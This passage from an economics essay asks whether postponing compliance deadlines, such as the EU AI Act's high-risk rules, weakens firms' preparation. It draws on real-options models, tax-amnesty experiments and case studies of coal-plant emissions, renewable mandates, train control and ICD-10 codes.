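Compliance spending often meets all three conditions, since nobody refunds staff time or legal fees. The earlier firm had c = 1, L = 2 and s = 0. If legislators will settle the matter while it still has time to prepare in a rush, at a cost of 1.3, waiting has an expected cost of 0.62 × 1.3, or about 0.81, compared with 1 for preparing now. The cost of rushing replaces L in the formula and raises the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.77, so the firm would have waited even before the delay. It would also have waited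 with s = 0.4, where the cut-off is 0.67.

The strategy works only if the news arrives in time. The EU's postponement came into force only weeks before the old deadline. A firm that needed ten months to prepare could not have waited for it, and if it had done nothing by the spring, it was betting that the postponement would pass. The November 2025 proposal made that bet look good, but the proposal could have failed. Rushing may also cost more than a firm expects if its competitors wait for the same news and then all want the same consultants.

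Pindyck notes that irreversibility matters less when a firm has little time left to delay. A postponement gives every firm more time to wait, including firms that are sure the new date will hold, and this adds to the timing effect. Even those firms may wait for the unfinished technical standards. Waiting makes sense for conformity work but much less for an inventory, which is unlikely to change much with the standards.

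Pindyck concluded that stability and credibility may do more to encourage investment than tax incentives or interest rates. But his example is a factory, which a firm must buy whole or not at all. A firm can comply with a rule in many small steps and stop at any of them, so it has less reason to do nothing while it waits.

### Gaining from being unready

So far, the firm has taken p as given. A large firm, or an industry that acts together, may be able to change it.

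Yao (1988), in *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control*, analysed this possibility for carmakers facing an emissions standard that required new technology. In the model, as Puller (2006) summarises it in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, the industry decides jointly how much to invest, while the regulator cannot commit to the standard in advance and does not fully know what the industry could achieve. Under those conditions the carmakers gain by investing too little. If the technology isn't ready as the deadline approaches, the regulator can't easily tell whether the problem was hard or the companies hardly tried, and either way enforcement has become expensive. Success can also lead to a stricter standard, because the regulator learns that one is possible.

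Kleit (1988), in *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations*, modelled how far short of a standard a firm would choose to fall. The firm can improve its product before the standard's date or make up the difference afterwards, generally at a higher cost. The agency always wants to enforce the standard. The head of government would rather relax a standard that firms aren't ready for, but the firm doesn't know whether this leader is strong enough to overrule the agency. If the firm misses by a little, even a strong leader lets the agency enforce the standard, because granting relief would reveal the leader's strength and the firm would then invest nothing ahead of the next standard. If the firm misses by a lot, enforcement is so costly that a strong leader grants relief. The firm therefore either meets the standard or misses it by a wide margin, since a firm that is nearly ready has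 paid for most of the work and still won't get relief.

Kleit also calculated how likely relief can be before firms stop investing. If the government cares about the next period almost as much as the present one, the standard holds as long as firms put the chance of a strong leader below a ceiling of between 0.43 and 0.55, depending on costs. This means firms must believe the chance of enforcement is at least about even. For a very impatient government, the ceiling drops to between 0.15 and 0.20. Kleit gives an approaching election as one reason for impatience. Under a patient government, an industry that put the chance of enforcement at 0.62 would meet the standard and one that put it at 0.42 would miss it. These figures match the earlier example, but the match means little because that example's numbers were invented.

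When Kleit raised the cost of late improvements from the same as early ones to six times as much, the ceiling fell from 0.55 to 0.43. The higher cost gave firms a stronger reason to invest early, but it gave the government an even stronger reason not to enforce. The simple formula leaves out this second effect because it holds p fixed, so raising L always encourages preparation. That is reasonable if L is mostly a fine, which the government loses little by imposing. But if L is mostly products disappearing from hospitals, the government also wants to avoid it, and p falls as L rises.

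Kleit's remedy was to make government less "reasonable" by having a stubborn agency set policy and limiting the leader's power to stop it. The EU had no such arrangement for its high-risk rules, since the institutions that set the August 2026 date also moved it.

Other policies have the same weakness. Gersbach and Glazer showed in *Markets and regulatory hold-up problems* that firms may refuse to invest in order to force a regulator to abandon a rule, and that an emissions tax may not prevent this. Tradeable permits can, and every firm may then invest even if nobody trades a permit.

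Puller adds a reason for firms to do the reverse. In an industry with a few large competitors, a firm that is ahead on compliance may want a strict rule because it hurts the others more. The appliance maker Whirlpool, for example, invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for tighter efficiency standards. In Puller's model, this motive can offset much of the harm from a regulator that can't commit itself, and such a regulator may even get more innovation than one that can. Similarly, a large AI company that has finished its compliance program might prefer the deadline to hold if its smaller rivals haven't finished theirs. It might not say so in public, since it may also want to avoid stricter rules elsewhere.

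### When nobody is ready

Most firms covered by the high-risk rules are too small to move a deadline alone, but together, like the house builders on the flood plain, they can unintentionally force the government to move it.

Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, studied this for banks. A bank can fund itself with short-term debt, which lets it grow faster but leaves it in trouble if a crisis comes and lenders want their money back. The central bank can then help by cutting interest rates, but the cut distorts the whole economy. Much of that distortion is the same whether a few banks need help or nearly all of them do, so the central bank won't act for a few reckless banks but has little choice if most have been reckless. A bank that expects most others to take the risk therefore does better to take it too.

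Under certain conditions, their model has two opposite outcomes, and in each the banks' expectations prove correct. If banks expect a tough central bank, they keep enough cash to survive a crisis, and the central bank has no reason to rescue anyone. If they expect a soft one, they keep no cash, and a crisis leads to an extreme bailout.

A postponement, like an interest rate cut, applies to every firm, ready or not. It causes about as much political embarrassment and loss of public protection whether it helps fifty firms or fifty thousand, so legislators have more reason to postpone when many firms are unready. Wang, Cho and Scheller‐Wolf (2020), in *Green Technology Development and Adoption*, assumed a similar link for pollution rules, with an agency more likely to adopt a stricter standard if more firms can already meet it.

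The preparation formula shows what follows for a single firm. Suppose that

p = 0.2 + 0.6 × (share of firms that are ready)

If every other firm prepares, p is 0.8, above the cut-off of 0.5, so the last firm should prepare too. If no other firm prepares, p is 0.2 and the last firm should wait. With identical firms, there are therefore two stable outcomes: either all prepare or none do. The tipping point between them is here at 50 percent of firms preparing. Above that share, more firms gain by preparing, and below it, firms that are preparing gain by stopping.

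Suppose 70 percent of firms are on course to be ready, so p is 0.62. A delay then lowers p by 0.2 at every level of readiness, which makes it 0.42 at 70 percent. The tipping points move as follows.

| Share of spending that is useful anyway | Tipping point before the delay | Tipping point after the delay |
|---|---|---|
| None (s = 0) | 50% | 83% |
| 40 percent (s = 0.4) | 29% | 63% |

In an industry where s is 0, 70 percent was enough before the delay but is too little after it. Firms start to drop out, which lowers p and leads more to drop out, until nobody prepares and p reaches zero. In an industry where s is 0.4, 70 percent is still enough, and preparation spreads to every firm. The same modest initial drop in belief can therefore do much more damage than the single-firm calculation suggests, or none at all, depending on s.

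Real firms differ, so some can keep preparing when others stop. If at least 63 percent of firms have an s of 0.4, they can keep preparing after the delay even if all the rest stop. Kleit similarly found that a standard is easier to enforce on a large number of firms only if their costs differ. If legislators ignored readiness when deciding whether to postpone, p would not depend on what other firms did, and there would be only one possible outcome instead of two.

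In Farhi and Tirole's model, banks also choose which risks to take, and they choose risks that make them fail at the same time as other banks, because that is when rescue comes. The equivalent for an AI firm is to be late for the same reason as everyone else. A firm delayed by a missing technical standard can expect other firms to be late too, and relief will probably follow, while a firm delayed by its own chaotic records may be late alone and get no relief. Unready firms therefore have an incentive to blame missing standards, whatever the real cause of their delay.

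Managers' concern for their reputations may add to the herd effect. Glazer and Lave cite work by the economists Scharfstein and Stein on managers who invest only if other firms do, because a mistake hurts their reputations less if everyone made it. A compliance chief would look foolish after spending a large budget on a rule that never took effect, but could blame the EU if the whole industry was unready.

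### Early investors and hold-up

In the models of Yao and Kleit, governments give way because firms have not invested. In carbon policy, the danger is that governments give way after firms have invested. Helm, Hepburn and Mash (2003), in *Credible carbon policy*, traced this problem to governments that have several goals, energy investments that can't be undone, and the freedom to go back on a promised carbon tax or permit scheme. A companion paper, *Time inconsistent environmental policy and optimal delegation* (2003), applies the time-inconsistency argument to the tax. Once a high carbon tax has persuaded firms to invest in low-carbon technology, the government can cut it to get cheaper energy or win votes. Firms expect this, so they don't invest in the first place.

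Economists call this hold-up. One side makes an investment it can't recover, and the other then changes the terms. With the carbon tax, the firm's investment pays off only if the tax stays high, because the tax raises its dirtier competitors' costs. With the AI Act, a firm that has spent c on compliance loses c − s if legislators then soften the rule, and it has to compete with firms that kept their money. If c is 1 and s is 0.4, it is 0.6 worse off than a rival that did nothing.

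*Regulatory hold-up in the European car industry*, an undergraduate thesis (Petersson, 2026), describes a recent dispute of this kind. In 2025, after pressure from the industry, the European Commission put off compliance with fleet emission standards until 2027. Manufacturers that had already invested heavily in electric cars objected that the decision weakened the credibility of the rules and gave them less reason to invest further. They had an obvious interest in saying so, since the delay helped their competitors. But that interest is central to the theory, and it means a postponement can turn a rule's supporters into skeptics.

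How strongly this applies to AI compliance depends on when firms bear the costs. The carbon tax costs consumers money every year, so a government always has something to gain by cutting it. If most of the cost of AI compliance comes at the start, a government gains little by softening the rule after firms have paid. If most of it comes from running the system, as with human reviewers who check each decision, the government continues to have something to gain by softening the rule.

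Money already spent can also make a firm more likely to prepare for a new date. Suppose a firm had done 80 percent of its preparation when the postponement came, and all of that work is still usable. It has only 0.2 left to spend. If L = 2 and the remaining work has no other use, its cut-off is now 0.1, so it should finish preparing even if it thinks the new date will probably slip. The harm from hold-up is more likely to appear in the next project, when the firm decides whether to start early again. A last-minute postponement may therefore do less damage to preparation for the same rule than to preparation for later ones.

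### Pressure that does not depend on the date

The calculations above treat the official date as a firm's only reason to prepare, but there may be others. A hospital buying diagnostic software could require logs and test results in the contract long before December 2027. An insurer could ask for them before insuring a developer against claims, and a court hearing a negligence case could ask what a careful developer would have done, whether or not the AI Act applied yet. European law on discrimination and data protection already covers many of the same systems.

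Let m be the loss that an unready firm expects from these sources whatever happens to the rule. The firm should then prepare if

p > (c − s − m)/(L − s)

With c = 1, L = 2 and s = 0, an m of 0.2 lowers the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.4, so the firm that stopped preparing when p fell to 0.42 now continues. Moderate pressure from customers could cancel the effect of one delay, at least for a firm near its cut-off.

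The size of m will vary widely between firms. A supplier to hospitals or banks probably faces a large m, while a small company that uses AI to screen its own job applicants may face almost none. m can also depend on the date the law takes effect. If a contract only requires a supplier to obey "applicable law", the supplier has no new duties under it until the law applies, so a postponement relaxes the contract as well. A supplier whose contract lists specific tests and records would still have to provide them.

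## Experiments and statistical studies of reversed rules

In theory, the same delay can leave a whole industry still preparing to comply or stop its preparations altogether, depending on numbers that aren't in the statute. The cleanest test would be to postpone a deadline for a random half of the firms and compare the two halves. Researchers have mostly had to study what governments happened to do, such as forgiving tax evaders, repealing electricity laws and defending a pollution rule in court for more than three years. A repeal, or a serious threat of one, is more drastic than a delay, so where these studies find a large effect, a postponement would probably have a smaller one.

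### Waiting for the next amnesty

A tax amnesty lets people who have evaded tax pay what they owe without prosecution. It resembles a grace period but covers past behavior. Governments often promise that an amnesty will be the only one. But US states have run more than 110 since 1980, according to Müller's *Essays in Taxation* (2014), so taxpayers have some reason to expect another.

*Amazing Grace* (Alm, McKee and Beck, 1990) reports a laboratory study of this. *Explaining Tax Compliance* (Alm, 1996) describes the design that most such experiments share. Students receive income in each round and choose how much to report. They pay tax on that amount and face some chance of an audit and a fine. At the end they keep their earnings, usually $10 to $30.

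*Tax Amnesty and Political Participation* (Torgler and Schaltegger, 2004) summarizes an experiment in which average compliance fell after a tax amnesty. The drop came from players who had been moderately compliant, while the most honest players stayed honest. The amnesty also lowered the enforcement players expected, because those who had been offered one were more likely to expect another, even though the "government" in the experiment had stressed that there would be none.

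However, Alm and colleagues found that compliance ended up higher when tougher enforcement came with an amnesty than when it came without one. A regulator that postpones a deadline and hires inspectors in the meantime might similarly lose less credibility than one that only postpones, although the experiment did not involve waiting for a rule to take effect.

An expected amnesty can reduce tax compliance before it happens. In a theoretical model by Malik and Schwab, in *The Economics of Tax Amnesties*, people report less income as an amnesty becomes more likely. Müller tested a version of this idea on 120 people at the University of Mannheim. They played 60 rounds, and in half of these they could confess to evasion at any time, pay the tax and escape the fine. The probability of an audit varied. Some players knew the current probability, others only the previous round's, and the rest nothing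 about it.

The standing amnesty lowered compliance by about 9 percent among players who knew the current probability. It had no effect on those who knew nothing about the probability, and the effect on the remaining group was in between. Müller calls this an insurance effect, because people evade more if they can still confess when an audit becomes likely. *Tax amnesties and the insurance effect* (2024), a later study, put the drop at 9 to 10 percent.

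Firms that follow a proposed postponement through the legislature are in a similar position to the informed players. But players who confessed paid only the tax they already owed, while a late start may cost a firm a great deal. The insurance effect is therefore probably weaker for compliance work that takes many months.

Harm is harder to find outside the laboratory. Alm and Beck (1993), in *Tax Amnesties and Compliance in the Long Run*, studied Colorado's 1985 tax amnesty and concluded that a typical amnesty is unlikely either to raise much new revenue or to weaken voluntary compliance. Tax collections between 1980 and 1989 showed virtually no lasting change in level or trend. However, the state also stepped up enforcement after the amnesty, which should have raised collections. The lack of change could therefore mean either that the amnesty did no harm or that tougher enforcement offset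 the harm.

Müller cites a study by Luitel and Sobel of 37 US states from 1980 to 2004, which linked tax amnesties to lower revenue afterwards and found a larger drop after repeated ones. This fits the idea that a second exception reduces a rule's credibility more than the first. But states may repeat amnesties because their revenue is already falling, and statewide totals can't show which came first.

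Gil, Holz and colleagues, in *Toward an understanding of tax amnesty take-up*, ran a much larger experiment with the tax authority of the Dominican Republic. It covered 125,452 taxpayers who together owed 5.5 percent of GDP. Some of them received messages about the prospect of future amnesties. An earlier version of the paper, *Toward an Understanding of Tax Amnesties*, reports no sign of harm to later payments. This is reassuring, but the experiment varied only the messages, and the amnesty itself was open to everyone.

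In an experiment with 122 participants, 68 in Switzerland and 54 in Costa Rica, Torgler and Schaltegger let players vote on whether to hold an amnesty. Players generally voted against it, and compliance rose afterwards, but only if they had discussed the question before voting. Müller lists a later version of this experiment among those that contradict Alm's result. The two results may not conflict, because people who have voted down an amnesty have seen their group refuse to make an exception. This suggests that a legislature could gain credibility by openly debating a postponement and rejecting it.

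An institution can also lose credibility without breaking a promise. In laboratory economies run by the economists Fatemeh Mokhtarzadeh and Luba Petersen, participants trusted a central bank's projections less after it made larger forecasting errors, at least when the projections were fairly complex. A start date that depends on unfinished technical standards is partly a forecast, so firms might doubt the next date because the last one was wrong, even if they think the legislators were sincere.

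### Getting used to weak enforcement

A lenient period may do harm even when everyone believes that strict enforcement will follow. Bruttel and Friehe (2010), in *On the path-dependence of tax compliance*, had 224 students at the University of Konstanz earn money over 20 rounds by finding numbers in a grid. The students chose how much of this income to declare and paid 30 percent tax on the declared amount. The fine was either four or eight times the tax evaded, and the chance of an audit was either 10 or 20 percent. For some groups, either the fine or the chance of an audit changed after round ten, and a message on the screen gave them the new figure.

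The table shows how much of their income students declared in the last ten rounds.

| Rule in rounds 11–20 | Same rule from the start | Opposite rule in rounds 1–10 |
|---|---|---|
| High fine | 47.2% | 31.9% |
| High audit probability | 41.1% | 31.6% |
| Low fine | 21.1% | 34.0% |
| Low audit probability | 21.1% | 22.2% |

Students who had first played with a low fine declared about 15 points less under the high fine than students who had faced it throughout. They had no reason to doubt the new fine, because the experimenters announced and applied it. Bruttel and Friehe suggest that people judge an outcome against what they are used to. If so, a lenient start can lower compliance through an effect distinct from timing and credibility.

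Some of the gap may be due to chance. In the first ten rounds, the students who would later face the high fine declared 15.9 percent of their income, while another group under identical rules declared 22.7 percent. That difference was well within the range of chance, but it suggests that the first group may have been slightly less honest to begin with. Strict enforcement also had a lasting effect in only one of the two cases. Students who moved from a high fine to a low one kept declaring more than the others, but students who moved from frequent audits to rare ones declared hardly any more.

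The experiment is most relevant to grace periods like South Korea's. It is less relevant to the EU's high-risk duties, since no firm has experienced any enforcement of them. Alm also warns that a laboratory can't reproduce jail or social stigma. It is even harder to generalize from students with a few euros at stake to a large company's compliance department.

### Power plants that might be exempt

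Better evidence on whether firms prepare less for a doubtful rule comes from American coal plants. In May 2005 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced the Clean Air Interstate Rule, which aimed to cut sulfur dioxide in the eastern United States. Plants already needed one permit for each ton they emitted, and from January 2010 those under the new rule would need two. They could save unused permits for later, so they had a financial reason to start cutting emissions at once.

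Florida, Minnesota and Texas argued in court that they were too far from the affected areas to belong in the program. In December 2008 the court let Minnesota out and kept the other two in. For the three and a half years before that decision, plants in these three states had therefore been less likely to face the rule than plants elsewhere in the program. Dorsey (2017), in *Waiting on the Courts*, used this difference to measure the effect of uncertainty. Other lawsuits threatened the entire rule, but Dorsey assumed that they created about the same uncertainty for all the plants.

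Average emission rates, in pounds of sulfur dioxide per million BTU of fuel burned, changed as follows.

| Location of coal units | 2004 | 2009 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other states under the rule (880 units) | 1.406 | 1.077 | −0.329 |
| Florida, Minnesota and Texas (81 units) | 0.705 | 0.625 | −0.080 |
| States outside the rule (200 units) | 0.574 | 0.532 | −0.042 |

Units in the three states cut much less, but they were also much cleaner at the start and had less left to cut. Dorsey therefore compared each unit with its own past, using the model

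emission rate = β₁ × challenger + β₂ × covered + unit effect + year effect

"Covered" is 1 for every unit in the planned program between 2005 and 2009, and "challenger" is 1 in those years for units in the three states that sued. The estimate of β₂, the effect of expecting the rule, was −0.142. The estimate of β₁, the amount of that effect that the extra doubt removed, was 0.129. The doubt removed about nine tenths of the reduction, so units in the three states cut hardly more than units that had never expected the rule.

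This effect is very large, so alternative explanations matter. Companies in Florida, Minnesota and Texas might have been less willing to spend money on clean air. Dorsey checked this by looking only at companies with plants both inside and outside the three states, and doubt still removed the whole reduction. The three states had also responded normally to an earlier sulfur program. When he matched each unit to units elsewhere with similar characteristics, including 2004 emissions, the estimated effect was somewhat smaller, at 0.09 to 0.12. Among states with a Republican governor and appointed utility commissioners, as all three had, the effect was similar in size but no longer statistically significant, because this comparison left out three quarters of the data. Only three states sued, so anything else that happened to them in those years could also affect the result.

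The plants could cut emissions in two ways. A scrubber, which removes sulfur from the exhaust, costs a lot to build and little to run. Switching to low-sulfur coal takes little investment and can be reversed. Units in the three states were 12 percentage points less likely than others under the rule to install a scrubber by 2009, with an uncertainty range of about 1 to 23 points. Weaker evidence suggests that they bought low-sulfur coal instead. Both findings fit the theory of waiting, which predicts that firms will delay spending they can't recover and favor measures they can reverse.

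The units in Texas and Florida also caught up. Scrubbers take one to two years to install, and in 2010 these units became more likely than others to add one. None of Minnesota's nine remaining units without scrubbers did so in 2010 or 2011. Much of the lost preparation in Texas and Florida was therefore only delayed, which is encouraging for anyone worried about a postponed rule. But the units began catching up only after a court had settled the matter. A new date set by a legislature doesn't settle it in the same way, because the legislature can move the date again.

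Dorsey estimated that waiting cost plants in Texas and Florida $333 million in extra permits. Plants in Minnesota saved $81 million by not building scrubbers they turned out not to need, which leaves a net cost of $252 million. The $333 million figure probably overstates what waiting cost the companies, because it doesn't subtract what they gained by paying for scrubbers later.

Doubt raised emission rates by 0.238 among plants that sold power on the open market, but by only about 0.07 among plants whose prices a state regulator set to cover their costs. A company that can pass its costs on to customers has less reason to wait. By the same logic, an AI supplier whose customers will pay for compliance should react less to a delay than one that has to absorb the cost.

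Dorsey knew which plants had more reason to doubt the rule, but not how much they doubted it. If plant managers in Texas thought they had an even chance of escaping the rule, we can infer little from the result about a delay that lowers firms' belief that a rule will apply from 0.9 to 0.8. The plants also faced possible exemption, which is closer to repeal than to delay, and the EPA had not gone back on its word. So the evidence is strong that firms prepare less when they doubt a rule, but it doesn't show that a postponement creates as much doubt as these plants had.

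### A repealed law and the next promise

Fabrizio (2013), in *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment*, comes closest to testing whether a broken promise damages belief in a different one. Between 1996 and 2001, 24 US states passed laws to restructure their electricity industries, generally by opening local monopolies to competition. Eight repealed them between 2001 and 2007. Many states also adopted renewable portfolio standards, which require a certain share of electricity to come from sources such as wind and solar. Fabrizio asked whether these mandates prompted less construction in states that had repealed their restructuring laws.

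Investment in wind farms is a good test of whether investors believe a state's promises. A wind farm is expensive to build and to move, and it is worth much less if the state drops the mandate, so investors have to consider whether the state will keep it for many years.

The simplest comparison is in slides for an early version of the study, *Investments Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Fabrizio, 2011). In states without a repeal, average new renewable capacity grew roughly sevenfold after the mandate, from 28 megawatts a year to 204, while in states with a repeal it little more than doubled, from 45 to 108.

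Renewable energy was growing nationwide, however, and states differ in wind, wealth and politics. Fabrizio therefore used data on 49 states from 1990 to 2010 to estimate a model of roughly this form:

log(expected new megawatts) = state effect + year effect + β₁ × mandate + β₂ × mandate × repeal + β₃ × mandate × restructured + controls

The controls included electricity prices, population, existing renewable capacity and the share of Democrats in the legislature. The state effect removes any fixed difference between states, and the year effect removes nationwide trends. The coefficient of interest, β₂, measures how much weaker the response to a mandate was in states with a repeal.

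| Term | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate (β₁) | 0.863 | 0.440 |
| Mandate × repeal (β₂) | −1.349 | 0.413 |
| Mandate × restructured (β₃) | 0.322 | 0.451 |

Because the model is in logarithms, a coefficient of −1.349 means that a mandate multiplied investment by a factor only about a quarter as large in a state with a repeal as in an otherwise similar state without one. If a mandate tripled investment in the state without a repeal, it would have left investment unchanged or slightly lower in the state with one. The uncertainty is wide, from about an eighth as large to nearly three fifths, but even the top of that range is a substantial loss.

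Fabrizio also replaced the yes-or-no measure of a mandate with the amount of renewable electricity that a state still needed to meet it. The coefficient of investment on this gap was 0.093 in states without a repeal and about 0.011 in states with one. When she added the gap in the surrounding region, she found that developers responded to regional demand too, and that a repeal in their own state did not weaken that response. Developers still seemed willing to build in states with a repeal, as long as they were not relying on the state's own mandate.

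This is good evidence for a loss of trust, but a change in market access could also explain it. A repeal shows investors that a state can change its mind, but it also returns the electricity market to the old monopolies. Independent developers may then find it harder to sell power within the state while remaining free to sell it across the border, which would produce the same pattern even if every developer fully trusted the mandate. β₃ doesn't rule this out, because it compares restructured states with others and doesn't isolate the effect of a reversal.

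States that repeal laws may also be unusual in other ways. Fabrizio found no earlier difference in investment trends between states with and without mandates, and no sign that mandates were weaker in states with a repeal. She also got similar results when she replaced the actual repeals with predictions based on a state's institutions, such as whether voters elect its utility commissioners. That approach works only if such institutions affect renewable investment solely by making policy less stable, which is doubtful. For example, elected commissioners might dislike approving expensive wind contracts because voters would see the cost in their bills.

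The sample is also smaller than it looks. The full data set has 1,029 observations, one for each state and year, but the comparison of averages includes only 126 from states with both a repeal and a mandate. Over 21 years, that is six states. Only 26 of those observations come from after the mandate began, so one or two unusual states could strongly influence the result.

Dorsey also points out that a past repeal is only a proxy for how uncertain companies currently feel. The study links a broken promise to lower investment, but it infers what developers believed because nobody asked them.

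Even if the inference is right, the conditions here favored spillover because the same state made both promises to the same industry within a few years, and it repealed the first outright. The nearest match in AI policy is Colorado, which postponed its first AI law and then replaced it. The EU has only delayed its high-risk rules, so the credibility of its other AI rules should suffer less.

### Retroactive cuts and carbon prices

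After the financial crisis, several European countries cut subsidies for wind and solar plants that were already running. Sendstad and colleagues (2022) found that investment in renewable energy slowed in countries that made these retroactive cuts. This is a severe form of the hold-up problem, and worse than repealing a promise to future investors, because the cuts hit people who had already invested. A firm that prepared early for the AI Act's August 2026 deadline has lost some of its head start, but not income it was counting on. The study therefore shows how investors react to a much worse breach than any in the AI Act's record.

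Unlike these studies, the EU's carbon market provides a running measure of how far traders believe the EU will keep to its future limits. Companies must hand in an allowance for each ton of carbon dioxide they emit, and the EU limits the supply. Companies can save spare allowances for later years, so today's price depends partly on how scarce traders expect allowances to become. If traders think the EU will loosen its future limits, the price falls now.

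For about four years in the 2010s, an EU carbon allowance cost only around €5. Koch and colleagues (2016) found that news about possible changes to the supply of allowances helped explain sharp price drops that ordinary economic conditions could not. The price can react to such news whether or not the change happens. The finding is fairly direct evidence that political signals about a rule change how people expect it to be enforced, although it concerns the strictness of a limit rather than its start date. It also suggests that months of public argument about pausing the AI Act could have somewhat weakened belief in its deadlines before anyone voted on a delay.

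Belief in a policy can apparently return. The EU carbon price rose about tenfold between 2017 and 2021, to more than €80, while the EU passed reforms that tightened supply. Sitarz and colleagues (2024) argued that tighter supply could not explain the whole increase. In their model, short-sighted traders fit the earlier prices better, but only far-sighted traders could explain the later ones. They took this as a sign that the reforms had made the long-term limits believable. They also found that the price could collapse again if a crisis destroyed that confidence.

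This recovery is inferred from which version of a model fits best, and traders may have become more farsighted for other reasons. It is also unclear how far the result would apply to AI rules. The EU restored confidence in its carbon limits by changing the supply of emission allowances, which companies were already buying every year, so traders could see the effect quickly. Firms waiting for the AI rules due in December 2027 will see much less before then.

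## Case histories of postponed deadlines outside AI

None of these studies follows a postponed start date through to the end, but six case histories do, or nearly do. US authorities postponed the deadlines for automatic train braking and new medical codes, then enforced both rules. They also delayed an audit requirement for small companies, which they later dropped, and a set of car emission limits, which they later weakened. In Europe, the UK has repeatedly postponed its checks on imported food, and the EU has done the same with its deforestation law, at some cost to those who had prepared. For comparison, the EU's data protection law began to apply on the date legislators had set two years earlier.

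### Train control and medical codes: late but enforced

In September 2008, a commuter train in Los Angeles passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The next month Congress ordered railroads to install positive train control by the end of 2015 on main lines that carry passengers or certain toxic cargoes. The system slows or stops a train if the driver fails to.

That gave railroads seven years, and it was not enough. GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2015), which Congress's audit office published four months before the deadline, covered 29 railroads. Twenty expected to finish one to five years late, and three could not name a date. Only five expected to have the system working on their own tracks in time. (The last one had an exemption.)

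Freight railroads had worked toward the deadline, even though those figures alone might suggest that the industry never believed it. By the end of 2014 they had at least partly equipped 13,110 locomotives, up from 2,623 in 2011, and the number of trackside units had risen from 3,284 to 19,245. The 29 railroads put their total cost at $11.1 billion or more. They were late largely because the technology was late. The server software that the biggest railroads needed was still in final testing, and only two companies were making it. Each railroad also needed the regulator to approve a safety plan that could run to over 5,000 pages.

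The regulator said it could impose fines from January 2016, such as $25,000 for willfully failing to finish a stretch of track. The railroads made a bigger threat, warning Congress that without an extension they would probably have to shut down traffic on major lines throughout the country (METRO Magazine, *GAO*, 2015). An extension bill had stalled after a derailment in Philadelphia in May 2015 killed eight people on track where the system was not yet working, but Congress passed an extension that October.

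The new law moved the deadline to the end of 2018 and allowed up to two more years, but only for railroads that by then had installed all the hardware, obtained the radio spectrum, trained their staff and started running trains with the system on at least part of their network. Railroads also had to report their progress, and the regulator published the progress of each one.

Progress was still slow. Insurance Journal (2018) reported that in early 2018 the system was operating on 45 percent of the track owned by freight railroads and 24 percent of that owned by passenger railroads. About three months before the 2018 deadline, the chairman of a U.S. Senate hearing said that nine commuter railroads were at risk of not qualifying for more time. According to GAO, only four railroads finished by the 2018 deadline, and Progressive Railroading reported that almost all of the 42 covered received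 the two extra years. The conditions therefore did little to separate diligent railroads from slow ones, but they gave every railroad a list of things to finish by 2018. On 29 December 2020, two days before the final deadline, the regulator announced that the system was running on all 57,536 miles of track that required it.

Two fatal crashes after the original deadline, in Washington State in December 2017 and South Carolina in February 2018, were among those that safety investigators said the system could have prevented. But there is little sign that the first postponement made railroads doubt the rule. Congress had ordered the system after a disaster, and more disasters kept happening, so railroads had little reason to expect a repeal.

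The second case has better evidence about what people believed. ICD-10 is a set of diagnosis codes that American doctors and hospitals put on their bills to insurers. It replaced an older set, ICD-9, and everyone had to switch on the same day, since an insurer can't process a code that its computers don't recognize. The US health department set the switch for 1 October 2013. In 2012 it postponed the switch by a year, mainly because doctors said they were struggling to prepare while coping with other federal changes. In February 2014, the head of the agency that runs Medicare told a conference that there would be no more delays. About five weeks later, Congress put off the switch until at least October 2015, in a short clause of a bill about Medicare payments to doctors.

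*ICD-10 and the Provider* (2014), a set of NCVHS slides from a survey of healthcare providers, seems to describe the first of these delays. (NCVHS is a committee that advises the health department on data.) Asked about the delay's effect, providers reported in 47 percent of responses that they had continued to prepare, in 24 percent that they had "lost momentum/credibility", in another 24 percent that doctors had stopped paying attention, and in 5 percent that the budget had gone elsewhere. One slide summarized the added comments as "the code that cried wolf" and reported that doctors no longer believed the switch would happen. Unfortunately, the survey combined momentum and credibility in one answer, even though lost momentum may be only a timing effect.

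The Workgroup for Electronic Data Interchange (WEDI), an industry body, repeatedly surveyed readiness before and after the second delay. An impact assessment identifies which of a provider's systems and forms use the codes, and external testing means sending trial claims to insurers and other partners.

| WEDI survey | Providers that had completed an impact assessment | Providers that had started external testing |
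|---|---|---|
| October 2013 | About 50% | Not reported (60% expected to start by mid-2014) |
| August 2014 | About 50% | About 35% |
| February 2015 | About 33% | 25% |
| June 2015 | Not reported | About 20% (physician practices only) |

The figures come from trade press reports of the surveys. Health Data Management's *Survey Shows Providers Making Little ICD-10 Progress* gives the first two figures for impact assessments, and AJMC's *ICD-10 readiness varies greatly across healthcare industry* gives the expectations about testing. The later figures come from Electronic Health Reporter's *WEDI survey suggests mixed industry ICD-10 readiness*, the software vendor Dolbey, and HIT Consultant's *WEDI Survey Reveals ICD-10 Delay Negatively Impacted Provider Readiness* (2015).

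The fall in completed assessments from 50 to 33 percent must come mostly from a change in who answered, since a provider that has completed an assessment can't un-complete it. The survey grew from 324 providers in August 2014 to 796 the following February, and the newcomers may have been smaller practices that were further behind. The same problem affects the testing column. It is safer to compare what providers planned with what they did. In October 2013, three fifths expected to be testing by the middle of 2014, and only about a third were. That shortfall is real, but the timing effect could explain all of it, since Congress had just given everyone another year.

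The reasons providers gave are more informative. In the February 2015 survey, as Healthcare Dive reported, about two thirds said they had slowed or halted their work because of the delay, and around half said uncertainty over future delays had kept them from making more progress. Healthcare Innovation's *WEDI survey plenty of ICD-10 uncertainty remains* adds that more than half of the responses from insurers and software vendors also mentioned this uncertainty. This is about as close as any of the six cases comes to direct evidence of a credibility effect. The evidence is still self-reported, and uncertainty is easier to admit than neglect as a reason for being behind. But providers had good reason to be uncertain, because the last official assurance had lasted five weeks.

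By June 2015, less than four months before the switch to ICD-10 medical codes, fewer than half of physician practices said they were ready or would be. WEDI warned the health department about the possible impact on the industry. The switch went ahead on 1 October with very little disruption. In the first four weeks, Medicare denied 10.1 percent of claims, compared with a normal rate of 10 percent.

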